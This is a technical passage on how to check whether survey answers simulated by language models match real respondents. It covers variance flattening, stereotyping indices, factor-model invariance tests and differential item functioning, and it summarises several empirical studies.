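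*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) found this pattern in a 2024 Eurobarometer survey of attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) in the 27 EU countries. Conventional machine learning methods trained on the real answers predicted individuals best, but the standard deviation of their predictions was only about half the real one. Among the four language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest individual errors on general attitudes to AI and 54% of the real standard deviation. GPT-4.1 mini had larger errors but 85% of the real standard deviation. Spread can also be too large. Grok 4.1 Fast had 133% of the real standard deviation on the same attitudes, and its average was too low.

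The total spread can look right when the spread within groups is wrong, so researchers should also compare variances group by group. For questions with unordered answers, they can use the variation ratio, which is the share of a group that did not choose its most common answer. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compared simulated answers with the American National Election Studies. On one question, GPT-4 and the largest Llama model had ratios below 0.05 in 80% of subgroups, so over 95% of the simulated people in each of those subgroups gave the same answer. Researchers should calculate the ratio for the real data too, because real subgroups can also be nearly unanimous. On an immigration question, 30% of the real subgroups had ratios below 0.05, compared with close to 100% of the simulated ones.

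The best-known evidence of flattening comes from free-text answers. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers from 3,200 Americans in 16 groups, defined by race, gender, age or disability, with those of four models from 2023, using 100 responses per group for each question. On nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than people's. When the researchers sorted the responses into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three. When asked what it is like to be non-binary in America, models often described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, while one participant called the matter complicated and used both he/him and they/them.

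Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute flattening to training that rewards a model for producing more likely text. This can't be the whole explanation, because the standard training loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies, including those of rare answers. Later training on human preferences may also contribute. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a study by Kirk and colleagues in which such training sharply reduced the variety of a model's output. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its text incoherent, and the text still varied less than people's on three of the four measures.

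The same experiment found a different error, which the researchers call misportrayal. They asked some participants to answer as members of a group they did not belong to, and the models' answers often resembled these imitations more than the group's own answers. The effect was most consistent for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. When GPT-4 answered about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see images of crowds at the border. A model that repeats outsiders' ideas about a group can exaggerate how much the group differs from others while making its members seem alike.

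### How much group membership explains

Eta squared (η²) is the share of the total variance in answers that lies between groups:

η² = between-group variance / (between-group variance + within-group variance)

One measure of group differences is 0 if all groups have the same average answer and 1 if the groups differ but everyone within a group gives the same answer. Chen and colleagues subtract the score for people's answers from the score for the model's answers and call the result the stereotyping index. A positive index indicates over-determination, meaning that the model's answers depend more on group membership than people's do.

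The index was positive for all four models on both surveys. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variance in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models. Political views also explained about 10% of the variance in people's responses to a statement that men should work and women should look after the home, compared with 60 to 69% in the models. A larger model did not help, since Sonnet's median index was higher than Haiku's on both surveys. Eta squared treats answer codes as numbers, so the researchers repeated the test with Cramér's V, a measure of association that needs only categories, and got the same overall result.

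The smaller differences in this study need caution, because the model's eta squared is calculated from about 100 respondents per question and the human value from thousands. Small samples inflate eta squared. Even if group membership had no effect, eta squared would average (k − 1)/(n − 1) for k groups and n respondents, or about 0.06 for seven political categories and 100 people. This inflation could account for part of the median indices, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.14 where the output was reliable, but not for the 67%. Calculating the human value from the same 100 people would make the comparison fair.

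Chen and colleagues present over-determination as the opposite of flattening, using "flattening" to mean that differences between groups disappear. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson use it to mean that members of one group become too alike. The two findings are compatible, and flattening in this second sense is enough to raise eta squared. Suppose the between-group variance among real people is 0.10 and the within-group variance is 0.90, so eta squared is 0.10. The other rows show three simulations of the same people.

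| | Between-group variance | Within-group variance | Eta squared | Gaps between group means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Real size |
| Less variety within groups | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Real size |
| Wider gaps | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.31 | Doubled |
| Less variety and narrower gaps | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.50 | Halved |

If a model gets every group mean right but the variance within groups falls to 0.10, eta squared rises from 0.10 to 0.50. It can also reach 0.50 when the gaps between groups are half their real size, if the variance within groups falls further. A researcher who saw only the 0.50 might conclude that the model exaggerates group differences, even though it reproduces them in the first case and shrinks them in the second. Researchers therefore need to read eta squared alongside the raw gaps between group means.

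*Answering the persona, not the person* separates the two effects on a large sample. Its researchers matched 14,000 European Social Survey respondents with simulated ones and asked 15 questions about attitudes such as trust, immigration and obedience. The personas contained 31 facts about each person, including their answers to the 21 Schwartz value items. In the table, 1 is the variance of real people's answers, averaged over the questions.

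| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance the persona explains | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Remaining variance | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total variance | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

The models made both errors at once. Differences in persona produced two to three times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's, while answers from similar personas varied far less than they should. On whether children should learn obedience, the variance due to persona in each model exceeded the total variance in people's answers. The models relied heavily on whichever value was closest in meaning to the question. For example, belief in equal treatment accounted for 67% of the explained variance in support for reducing income differences in GPT-5-mini, compared with 14% in people.

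Interest in politics was an exception that resembles the last row of the worked example. The persona explained 44% of the variance in Gemini's answers and 41% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with 21% in people's. But Gemini answered "quite interested" for 80% of the people it simulated and GPT-5-mini for 89%, compared with 33% of real people, so the amount of variance explained by the persona was less than half what it is among people. Differences between kinds of people were therefore about 70% of their real size in Gemini's answers and 50% in GPT-5-mini's.

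### Raw gaps and target segments

The simplest measure of a raw gap is the difference between two group averages, or between the shares of two groups who agree. To compare more than two groups, D'Ecclesiis and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the simulated group averages by that of the real ones. On general attitudes to AI, the ratio across education groups ranged from 1.06 to 3.36, depending on the model. On attitudes to particular uses of AI at work, the ratio across age groups ranged from 0.52 to 0.61. The same models exaggerated some group differences and shrank others within a single survey, so a good result on one question is weak evidence about another. The models usually ranked the groups in the right order. On general attitudes, correlations between real and simulated group averages were at least 0.97, even where the simulated gaps were more than three times as wide as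 the real ones.

These errors matter when a team uses simulated people to find the group most likely to hold a view. For this case, Chen and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest groups. With single answers from Sonnet, the median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the GSS and 2.5 times on the WVS. The simulation's top group differed from the real one in 50% of GSS comparisons and 72% of WVS comparisons. In 28% of the WVS comparisons, the simulation showed a gap of at least 25 percentage points where the real gap was 10 or less, and for two other models this share reached 41%.

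One WVS question asks whether the government or people themselves should be responsible for providing for everyone. Real people's answers differed by less than 5 percentage points between education levels, while those of Sonnet's simulated people differed by 74. A campaign relying on the simulation would have needlessly written different messages for people with different levels of education.

The small samples also affect these results, since chance alone widens the gap between the highest and lowest of several small groups. The 74-point gap (95% confidence interval 60 to 86) is too large for chance alone to explain. The rate of wrong choices is harder to interpret because, if real groups barely differ, which one ranks highest is almost arbitrary and choosing another makes little difference.

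In *Necessary for What?*, by contrast, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) found that models made groups in two US surveys look more alike than they are. The researchers gave 14 models eight of a person's earlier survey answers and up to 15 demographic facts, then measured the probability the models assigned to each possible answer to a new question. The models kept group differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. The errors were largest for religion and ethnic origin.

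The method may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 55% for conservatives and 45% for liberals. Averaging the probabilities gives a gap of 10 percentage points. Taking the more likely answer each time makes every simulated conservative agree and every simulated liberal disagree, a gap of 100 points. The earlier answers in the prompts may also have made the models rely less on demographics. Researchers should therefore measure gaps on answers generated the same way as those they plan to use.

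A model can also reproduce a known difference between two groups by responding to the group's name, so a correct difference is weak evidence that it has represented the individuals. Wang, Shan and Ku randomly reassigned demographic records among respondents while leaving each person's earlier answers in place. The simulated group differences mainly followed the demographic label in the prompt, not the person who had given the earlier answers.

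### Why these checks are not enough

All these checks can be run on one item at a time, so they can miss errors in how items relate to each other. A variation on a thought experiment by Ahn and colleagues takes real answers to a values questionnaire and shuffles the answers to each item separately within each party. One Republican might now have a second Republican's answer about customs and a third's answer about religion. The shuffling doesn't change the averages, the answer distributions, the variance within each party or eta squared. But within a party, people who rate one tradition item highly are no longer more likely to rate the others highly, so the loadings fall to about zero. The items no longer measure differences among Republicans in attachment to tradition. Individual accuracy would probably fall, but researchers could not tell the cause from a low score alone.

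Differences in averages are ambiguous as well. If simulated Republicans rate an item about obeying rules too high, they may value conformity more than real Republicans do, or the item may have DIF. A researcher has to analyze several conformity items together to find out whether the item still measures the same value.

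## Testing whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in both samples

Multigroup confirmatory factor analysis uses several items together to distinguish a difference in a latent trait from an error on a single item. The researcher decides in advance which items measure which trait and fits that model to the real and simulated answers together. The researcher then tests how much worse the model fits when more of its parameters must be equal for both sources.

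### The factor model

The model splits each answer into a part that depends on the trait and a part that does not:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is a person's answer to an item, τ is the item's intercept, λ is its loading and η is the person's level of the latent trait. The error ε covers whatever affects the answer to that item alone, such as a misread word. The trait has no natural unit, so researchers usually set its average to 0 and its variance to 1 among real people, then estimate the average and variance for the simulated respondents.

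The item about religious customs might have a loading of 0.8 in both samples but an intercept of 3.5 for real people and 4.0 for simulated ones. If both samples have an average attachment to tradition of 0, their average answers will still differ by half a point, at 3.5 and 4.0. A researcher who assumed equal intercepts would attribute this gap to the trait and conclude that the simulated people were 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 standard deviations more traditional.

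Other items can reveal the mistake. If three more tradition items have the same loading and the same average in both samples, they imply a trait difference of 0, while the religious-customs item implies 0.625. No single trait difference matches all four items, so a model with equal intercepts fits badly.

However, the test can miss a bias shared by all the items. If the language model rates all four items half a point too high, a trait difference of 0.625 explains every average perfectly, and the statistical model fits well. We can't tell from these four items alone whether the simulated people are more traditional or the language model just gives high ratings.

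### What each step holds equal

| Step | What must be equal in both samples | What a pass allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which trait | Saying that the items group in the same way |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Comparing the trait's variance and its relations with other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Comparing average levels of the trait |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Comparing observed scores without a factor model |

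A simulation can pass the first three steps even if its answers vary much less than real people's. The variance of an item is λ²φ + θ, where λ is the loading, φ is the variance of the trait and θ is the variance of the error. With λ = 0.8, φ = 1 and θ = 0.6, real answers have a variance of 0.64 + 0.60 = 1.24. If φ is 0.25 and θ is 0.15 among simulated respondents, the variance is 0.16 + 0.15 = 0.31, so the standard deviation is half the real one. The loading and intercept have not changed, and two such items correlate at 0.52 in both samples. Only the strict step fails, because θ differs between the samples. A researcher can find this error earlier by comparing the two estimates of φ once the loadings have passed. The answers must be in their original units, because standardizing each sample separately would remove the difference.

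The four steps don't compare the correlations between traits either. Suppose universalism and power correlate at −0.3 among real people and −0.9 among simulated ones. Every item could still have the same loading and intercept in both samples, even though the simulation made two mildly opposed values nearly opposite. Latent correlations need to be compared separately, especially for Schwartz's values, because his theory is largely about which values go together.

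### The usual cut-offs

Researchers judge fit mainly by two indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) is

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df)/(χ²₀ − df₀)

where χ² measures the model's misfit and df, its degrees of freedom, is the misfit that chance alone would produce on average if the model were correct. The subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which no items correlate. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) expresses misfit per degree of freedom, so 0 is best. By convention, a CFI of at least .90 is acceptable and .95 is good, while RMSEA should be at most .08.

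Researchers judge the later steps by the change in fit. Under Fang Fang Chen's 2007 rule, a step passes if the CFI falls by at most .010 and the RMSEA rises by at most .015. Researchers sometimes relax these limits when comparing many groups. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), which compared countries, allowed changes of .02 in CFI and .03 in RMSEA for the loadings but kept the stricter limits for intercepts and error variances. A comparison of one real sample with one simulated sample has only two groups, so this reason for looser limits doesn't apply.

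The cut-offs can miss misfit in simulated answers, which often correlate too strongly. Strong correlations make the baseline model fit worse, which enlarges the denominator of the CFI. Suppose holding the loadings equal adds 45 to χ² − df. With a denominator of 3,000, the CFI falls by .015 and the step fails, but with a denominator of 6,000, it falls by only .0075 and the step passes.

A single index for a whole questionnaire can also mask a large error in one item, so researchers need item-level tests as well. In samples of 300, a change in the CFI of .011 is hardly different from one of .009. Running the same steps on two random halves of the real sample gives a human ceiling, since any fall in the CFI there comes from chance alone.

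### Four studies with GPT-4o-mini

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* provides the most direct evidence. Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues preregistered four studies and ran all four steps in each. They compared samples of roughly 300 British adults with about as many respondents simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The personas specified only age, gender and, in three of the studies, ethnicity.

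| CFI by step | Configural | Metric | Scalar | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: noticing climate change | .894 | .853 | .762 | .000 |
| Study 2: confidence with digital technology | .953 | .937 | .906 | .819 |
| Study 3: shame and guilt about using AI | .980 | .972 | .961 | .000 |
| Study 4: anxiety about AI | .962 | .956 | .949 | .390 |

Study 1 used 15 statements about noticing climate change in daily life, for example in the weather or the news. Typical real and simulated scores did not differ significantly on any of the four subscales, so a researcher who checked only those scores would have accepted the simulation. But the spread and shape of the distributions differed significantly on every subscale, and even the configural model did not fit well enough (CFI = .894, RMSEA = .099). Since the items did not group in the same way in both samples, the results of the later steps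 have no clear interpretation. Cipriani and colleagues suggest several reasons, including misinformation about climate change in the training data, but did not test them. If this happened because the subject is politically charged, questionnaires about values may have the same problem.

In Study 2, 25 items measured how competent people feel with digital technology, and each simulated respondent had the age and gender of a real one. The CFI indicated that the items grouped in the same way in both samples, though the RMSEA was .084. Requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI by .016, and requiring equal intercepts as well lowered it by a further .031. The study's own rule required both indices to stay within their limits, but Cipriani and colleagues called metric invariance "partially supported" because the RMSEA had risen by only .012.

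The correlations between real and simulated scores in Study 2 show that passing a configural test can mean little. All six simulated scores, including those for communicating online and staying safe online, correlated most strongly with the real score for solving technical problems. The simulated score for online safety, for example, correlated at .29 with real problem solving but only .20 with real online safety. The simulated items formed separate groups, but these did not track separate differences between real people. This was almost unavoidable because each persona specified only an age and a gender.

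In Studies 3 and 4, the researchers reversed the procedure, developing new questionnaires on simulated answers before giving them to people. In Study 4, the CFI fell by .006 for the loadings and .007 for the intercepts, so both passed. In Study 3, it fell by .008 for the loadings and by .011 for the intercepts, which is just over the limit. The researchers call this approximate scalar invariance in the text but mark it as supported in the table. Both questionnaires had an advantage over existing ones because the researchers had kept the items that formed clear groups in the model's answers.

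Simulated scores could still be inaccurate when a questionnaire passed this test. Real and simulated respondents differed significantly on shame and guilt in Study 3 and on four of the five subscales in Study 4. If the intercepts are equal, these are differences in the traits themselves. Age could explain part of the gap, since the simulated samples were about six years older on average.

Strict invariance failed in all four studies, and in two of them the model was inadmissible. The procedure made this failure likely because it compared single human answers with averages of three simulated ones. The researchers asked for each simulated person's answers with three differently worded prompts, then averaged the three answers to each item. If the errors in those answers are independent, averaging cuts the error variance to a third.

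The abstract is more favorable than these tables. It reports "consistent configural and metric invariance", but configural invariance held in three studies and metric invariance clearly held in two. It also reports full invariance between simulated men and women, which held in Studies 3 and 4, but equal intercepts lowered the CFI by .021 in Study 2 and failed outright in Study 1. Overall, the results suggest that one small model reproduced the grouping of items fairly often, the loadings about half the time, and the intercepts only on questionnaires built from its own answers.

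### The Lithuanian audit

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested far more models, 37 in all, in *Plausible but Not Valid*. They had each model answer as 100 of the 263 Lithuanian employees and scored it from 0 to 1. They weighted answer distributions and the correlations between items at 25% each, reliability and the indirect effect of attitudes on performance through engagement at 20% each, and group differences at 10%.

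They also scored answers from a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that uses no language model and no information about what the questions mean. It records how often people choose each answer to each item and how the items correlate. To produce a new respondent, it draws a set of correlated random numbers from a normal distribution and converts each number to an answer, so that every answer appears as often as it does among real people.

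| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The same 100 employees | 0.89 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 employees | 0.82 |
| Best language model (MiniMax-M3) | 0.81 |
| Median language model | 0.71 |
| Each item drawn separately from the real answers | 0.44 |

The human ceiling is 0.89 rather than 1 because real answers from 100 of the employees differ by chance from those of all 263. A copula fitted to all 263 scored 0.94, above the ceiling, but only because it had used the answers it was scored against. No language model scored higher than the copula fitted to other people, which is the fair comparison.

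This result depends partly on the weights. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave more weight to the indirect effect and group differences, the best model scored 0.80 and the copula 0.70. The copula also needs real answers to the same questionnaire, so a researcher without them can't use it. It is useful here as a baseline, because a score of 0.81 does not establish that a model represents these employees better than a table of correlations from their colleagues would.

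Even simulations with high scores did not produce individual respondents who looked real. A classifier trained to distinguish real from simulated respondents almost always succeeded, with a median AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It could not distinguish real respondents from those generated by the copula.

The simulated respondents chose the ends of the scale less often and the middle more often than people did. For the median model, the standard deviation of an item was 0.55 times the human value on work performance and 0.47 times on work engagement. The simulated answers were also too consistent across subscales. Two subscales count as distinct if items from different subscales correlate clearly less than items from the same one. Among real employees, 33% of subscale pairs failed this test, compared with an average of 67% among simulated ones.

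One explanation, which Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest but did not test, is that a model reduces a detailed persona to a single idea, such as "hardworking", and answers every item accordingly. The models also answered all 68 items in one call, so a tendency to stay consistent with earlier answers may have contributed.

Answers that all move together can create the appearance of causal chains, which would explain why simulated employees showed indirect effects where real ones showed none. The typical model had two of these false effects among the seven cases, and one model had six. The models also exaggerated the one real indirect effect, with a median of 0.42 compared with 0.16 in people. A regression trained on simulated answers predicted real employees' performance worse, on average, than giving everyone the same score (R² = −0.14, compared with 0.28 when trained on real answers). Researchers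 rely on relations like these when they treat loadings as equal in both samples.

*Factor similarity.* Tucker's φ measures how alike two sets of loadings are:

φ = Σλ₁λ₂ / √(Σλ₁² × Σλ₂²)

Researchers often treat φ above .85 as a sign of similar structure, but φ is high whenever all the loadings are positive and similar in size. If three items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 among people and 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 in the simulation, φ is .98 even though no item has the same loading in both. Searching for the best match between factors raises φ further. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore shuffled the item labels of each model's loadings 500 times and recalculated φ each time, to see how high it would be if items were matched at random.

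| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ with shuffled items | Models better than shuffled items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | .83 | .37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | .86 | .76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | .80 | .71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | .77 | .73 | 16 of 37 |

On work engagement, ten models did no better than shuffled items, including one with a φ of .856. On work performance, seven models had no usable factor solution, and all the others passed. The questionnaires probably explain the difference. Among real employees, a single general trait dominates the three questionnaires whose shuffled items still give a high φ, so shuffling changes little. On these questionnaires, neither failing the shuffling test nor passing the .85 threshold shows whether a model has the right structure.

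Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tried to test invariance through changes in the CFI, but left this out of their results because the factor models did not converge reliably, meaning the software found no stable estimates. They attribute this to short subscales and small samples. Compressed and overly consistent answers probably made it worse, since factor analysis needs items that vary and traits that are distinct. The audit is strong evidence about correlations and their consequences, but it does not show whether loadings or intercepts were equal. Researchers who have this problem should report how many models failed to converge, because dropping them would leave only the simulations with more usable data.

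### Structure that comes from the wording

Items that measure the same trait usually resemble each other in meaning. A model that gives similar answers to similar sentences will therefore group them correctly, no matter whom it is simulating.

Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, showed that value dimensions can be recovered from the wording of survey items alone, without real or simulated respondents. They used a language model to convert each item in the 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The researchers subtracted the average embedding of all 57 items to remove what the items have in common. They then treated the 57 numbers at each position in the lists, one from each item, as if they were one person's ratings.

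The resulting correlations among the 19 values resembled those from people in 49 countries (r = .74, or 55% of the variance). Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items for the same value go together, averaged .77, slightly higher than the .70 in human data. Random numbers gave an alpha of about zero. When Pellert and colleagues plotted the values so that similar ones lay close together, the values formed roughly the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts.

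The embeddings' similarity to the human pattern may come partly from the theory itself, since the questionnaire is public and the model's training data may have discussed it. The source matters little for a test of simulated people. Embeddings of the item sentences came close to the human pattern without any respondents' answers, so a simulation that reproduces the pattern may also have got it from the sentences. Real people respond to what the items mean too, so a match is not an error, but it isn't evidence that the model has represented anyone in particular. A configural failure is more informative than a pass, because grouping items by meaning is easy.

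The persona itself can also make questionnaire items correlate. *Not Yet*, by Wang, Zou and colleagues, compared human answers to two personality questionnaires with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3. Personas with little more than demographics produced answers that varied too little, so one condition described people with five adjectives at the same strength, such as "extremely friendly" and "extremely energetic". These adjectives state the trait the questionnaire measures, so the items would correlate even if the model only matched synonyms. The simulations still reproduced human results better for broad traits than for single items.

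### Whether models recognize what an item measures

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested the role of wording more directly by asking models whether a given item measured a given value. On the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, the models averaged .69 on the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect answers and falls with missed and false identifications. They averaged .09 on a comparison set of replies to real requests for advice and other everyday questions, although human raters had already linked each reply to particular values or personality traits.

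Eight open models then answered the questionnaire without a persona. The value an item was meant to measure explained 53% of the variance in a model's ratings (eta squared, calculated over items instead of people), compared with 23% for randomly assigned value labels. Song and colleagues also measured how likely the models were to write each of the everyday replies. The value linked to a reply explained no more of the variance in these likelihoods than random labels would.

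To test whether recognition caused the consistency, they rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious. In a personality questionnaire, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share of variance explained on that questionnaire fell from 49% to 24%, with drops in all eight models. On the values questionnaire it fell from 53% to 43%, with drops in five of the eight models, and the change was not statistically significant (p = .078). This is strong evidence that obvious wording produces the consistency for personality, but only suggestive evidence for values. However, the rewriting did not hide the values well, since the models' F1 score for recognizing them fell only from .70 to .63.

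Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, may increase the effect. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after this training. With the original value items, the share of variance explained rose from 42% to 61%. With the disguised items, it stayed at about 45%. All four models showed a smaller increase on the disguised items, but four models are too few to be conclusive.

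The same study used personas, such as a person over 80 or a right-wing person. It compared the resulting changes in the ten values with real group differences in the European Social Survey. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of differences and 0 means no relation, the questionnaire answers averaged .60 and the everyday replies −.03. The changes in the questionnaire answers were also more than three times as large as the real differences.

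This doesn't prove the questionnaire results false. Human raters said how similar each everyday reply was to their own thinking, while the study measured how likely the models were to write it. A closer comparison would have each simulated person rate the replies as the human raters did. Even so, a persona that changes answers to recognizable items may leave the model's other judgments unchanged, or change them in the wrong direction.

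False structure can also come from sources other than recognizable wording. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models without personas and found that one component explained 47.1% of the differences between models' scores. This component reflected how readily a model claimed to have inner experiences and how far it avoided socially desirable answers. Although the study compared models rather than simulated people, it shows that items on unrelated subjects can correlate for reasons other than the traits they were written to measure.

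### Harder checks

A reversed item describes the opposite of the trait, so agreeing with it lowers the score. Reversed items can resolve the ambiguity in the worked example. Suppose a model rates every item half a point too high. After the researcher reverses the scoring of the reversed items, their scores are half a point too low, while those of the ordinary items are still half a point too high. No difference in the trait can explain both errors, so the scalar step correctly fails.

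Results from reversed items have varied. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, models often agreed with both an item and its opposite, such as being introverted and being extraverted. In the Lithuanian audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that ordinary and reversed items correlated negatively, as they should, in all 31 models they checked. On average, the models' tendency to agree was slightly stronger than people's, by 0.24 standard deviations, but in one model the difference was 1.26.

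Schwartz's portraits have no reversed items, so a researcher would have to write some. Using opposite values instead is less reliable, because someone who rates both novelty and custom highly may care about both or may give high ratings to everything.

Researchers should give disguised rewordings of the questionnaire items to real people as well as to the model. If the reworded items correlate less with one another in both samples, the new wording is worse. If they still correlate for people but not for the simulation, the pattern in the simulation's original answers probably came from recognizable words.

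The researcher can randomly reassign items to traits, keeping the number per trait the same, and fit the configural model again. If the random groupings fit almost as well as the real one, good fit is little evidence that the responses have the expected structure. For values, it also helps to swap items only between neighbors on Schwartz's circle, because a test that mixes all ten values would mostly reward a language model for easy distinctions, such as telling power from benevolence.

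A researcher can run the same persona many times and factor-analyze the answers. These data contain no differences between people, so any structure must come from the model or the wording. Loadings from a varied set of personas should match human loadings clearly better than the loadings from the single persona do.

### Questionnaires about values

Neither Cipriani and colleagues nor Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a questionnaire about values, and no published study appears to have applied all four steps to a values questionnaire answered by both real and simulated respondents. The closest work compares rankings or correlations.

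*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) is the closest study in subject. It compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude items. The simulated answers were much more tightly correlated than the real ones, both by the share of variance one component explained and by a measure that uses all the correlations at once. So the excess consistency in the Lithuanian audit also appears outside questions about work. But the items measured attitudes rather than value judgments, and overall correlation does not show which loadings or intercepts were wrong.

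*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) used the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire and data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. It compared how language models and people ranked the 19 values and how the values correlated. An invariance test on this version has to cover several values together, because each value has only three items. Three items have three variances and three covariances, and a one-trait factor model has six numbers to estimate (three loadings and three error variances). If a value is tested alone, the model therefore fits any ordinary set of answers perfectly, and the configural step can't fail.

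*Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) provides suitable human data for moral foundations. It used 1,282 Norwegians' answers to the older, 30-item moral foundations questionnaire, which has six items per foundation. Care and fairness correlated at .61, and correlations among loyalty, authority and purity ranged from .64 to .67. Care and fairness correlated with the other three foundations at only .08 to .37. A simulation that made people generally "moral" or "not moral" would raise these low correlations, so they make a good test of whether simulated answers are too consistent.

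The European Social Survey may be the best starting point, because Davidov and colleagues have established which grouping of its value items fits people's answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* matched simulated respondents to 500 real ones in each of 28 countries, but it included the real respondents' answers to the value items in the personas. A researcher could remove those answers, ask the simulated people the value items instead, and fit the seven-value model to both sources within each country. With 500 people per country, the researcher could test whether the loadings match before comparing how much simulated and real people value security or tradition.

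## Finding the single questions that shift

When a simulation fails the scalar step, at least one item has a different intercept in the simulated answers, but the fit indices don't show which one. Testing each item separately for differential item functioning (DIF) can show which ones have shifted.

### Matching people on the trait

A DIF test compares real and simulated people with the same level of the latent trait. The simplest methods match them on a rest score, which is the sum of a person's ratings on every item for the same value except the one being tested. Suppose someone rates four tradition items 5, 4, 6 and 2, and the researcher is testing the last one. The rest score is 15, so the researcher compares this person's 2 with the ratings that other people with a rest score of 15 gave the last item. Leaving out the tested item keeps a shifted answer from distorting the match.

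Matching people on rest scores works poorly when the scale is short. In the older European Social Survey scale, conformity and tradition have only four items between them, so each rest score is the sum of just three answers. The MFQ-2 has six items per moral foundation, which makes the matching somewhat better.

Uniform DIF means that simulated respondents answer too high, or too low, by the same amount at every level of the trait. This happens when only the intercept differs. With non-uniform DIF, the gap changes with the trait because the loading differs. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) reviews methods for both kinds and stresses that all of them rely on an assumption about which items, or how many, have not shifted.

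### The Mantel–Haenszel method

The Mantel–Haenszel method sorts people into strata by their matching score and compares the odds of agreeing within each stratum. The odds are the number of people who agree divided by the number who do not. The method then combines the strata into a common odds ratio:

α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

In each stratum, A and B are the numbers of real people who agree and do not agree, C and D are the same counts for simulated people, and N is the total. If α is 1, real and simulated people with the same trait level are equally likely to agree.

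Suppose a researcher sorts people into three strata by their scores on tradition items known to be free of differential item functioning (DIF). Each stratum contains 200 real and 200 simulated people, who then answer another tradition item.

| Attachment to tradition | Real people who agree | Simulated people who agree | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 20 | 2.25 |
| Middle | 100 | 70 | 1.86 |
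| High | 160 | 130 | 2.15 |

Since N is 400 in every stratum, it cancels out:

α = (40 × 180 + 100 × 130 + 160 × 70) / (160 × 20 + 100 × 70 + 40 × 130) = 31,400 / 15,400 = 2.04

The odds of agreeing are about twice as high for real people as for simulated people who are equally attached to tradition. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US testing organization, converts this ratio to a scale called delta, on which 0 means no DIF:

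delta = −2.35 × ln(α) = −1.67

Under the usual ETS levels, as given in Briggs's course text *Differential Item Functioning*, an absolute delta below 1 is negligible, one between 1 and 1.5 is moderate, and one above 1.5 is large. The estimated shift in the example is therefore large. Simulated agreement is 10 percentage points too low in the bottom stratum and 15 too low in the other two. The 95% confidence interval for delta runs from −2.30 to −1.05, so a sample of this size clearly shows that the item has shifted, but not whether the shift is moderate or large.

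The direction of an odds ratio is easy to get backward, because software packages differ in which group they put on top. Briggs's text gives two opposite readings of an odds ratio below 1. A researcher should always check the direction against the raw percentages in each stratum.

Suppose a second tradition item has the same figures with the sources reversed, so that 20, 70 and 130 real people agree, compared with 40, 100 and 160 simulated people. Its delta is +1.67. Real people agree 300 times with the first item and 220 times with the second, while simulated people agree 220 and 300 times. Each source gives 520 agreements, so the averages for the two-item scale are identical. The totals also match within each stratum (60, 170 and 290), so even comparing scale scores among matched people would show no difference. But a researcher who shortened the questionnaire to the first item would find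 simulated people 13 percentage points less traditional than real people.

### Ordinal logistic regression

Mantel–Haenszel in this form needs two answer options, so a researcher has to split a six-point rating scale somewhere, for example between 3 and 4. Ordinal logistic regression uses the whole scale. It models the log odds, or logit, of giving a rating of r or higher:

logit P(Y ≥ r) = αᵣ + β₁θ + β₂S + β₃(θ × S) + β₄G + β₅(S × G)

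Y is the answer, and θ is the matching score or an estimate of the trait. S is the source (0 for real, 1 for simulated), and G is the group (here, 0 for Democrats and 1 for Republicans). Each αᵣ sets how common ratings of r or higher are. If the researcher scales θ so that 0 is the human average, the coefficients mean the following.

| Term | Meaning if the coefficient is not zero |
|---|---|
| Trait (β₁) | More traditional people rate the item higher, as they should |
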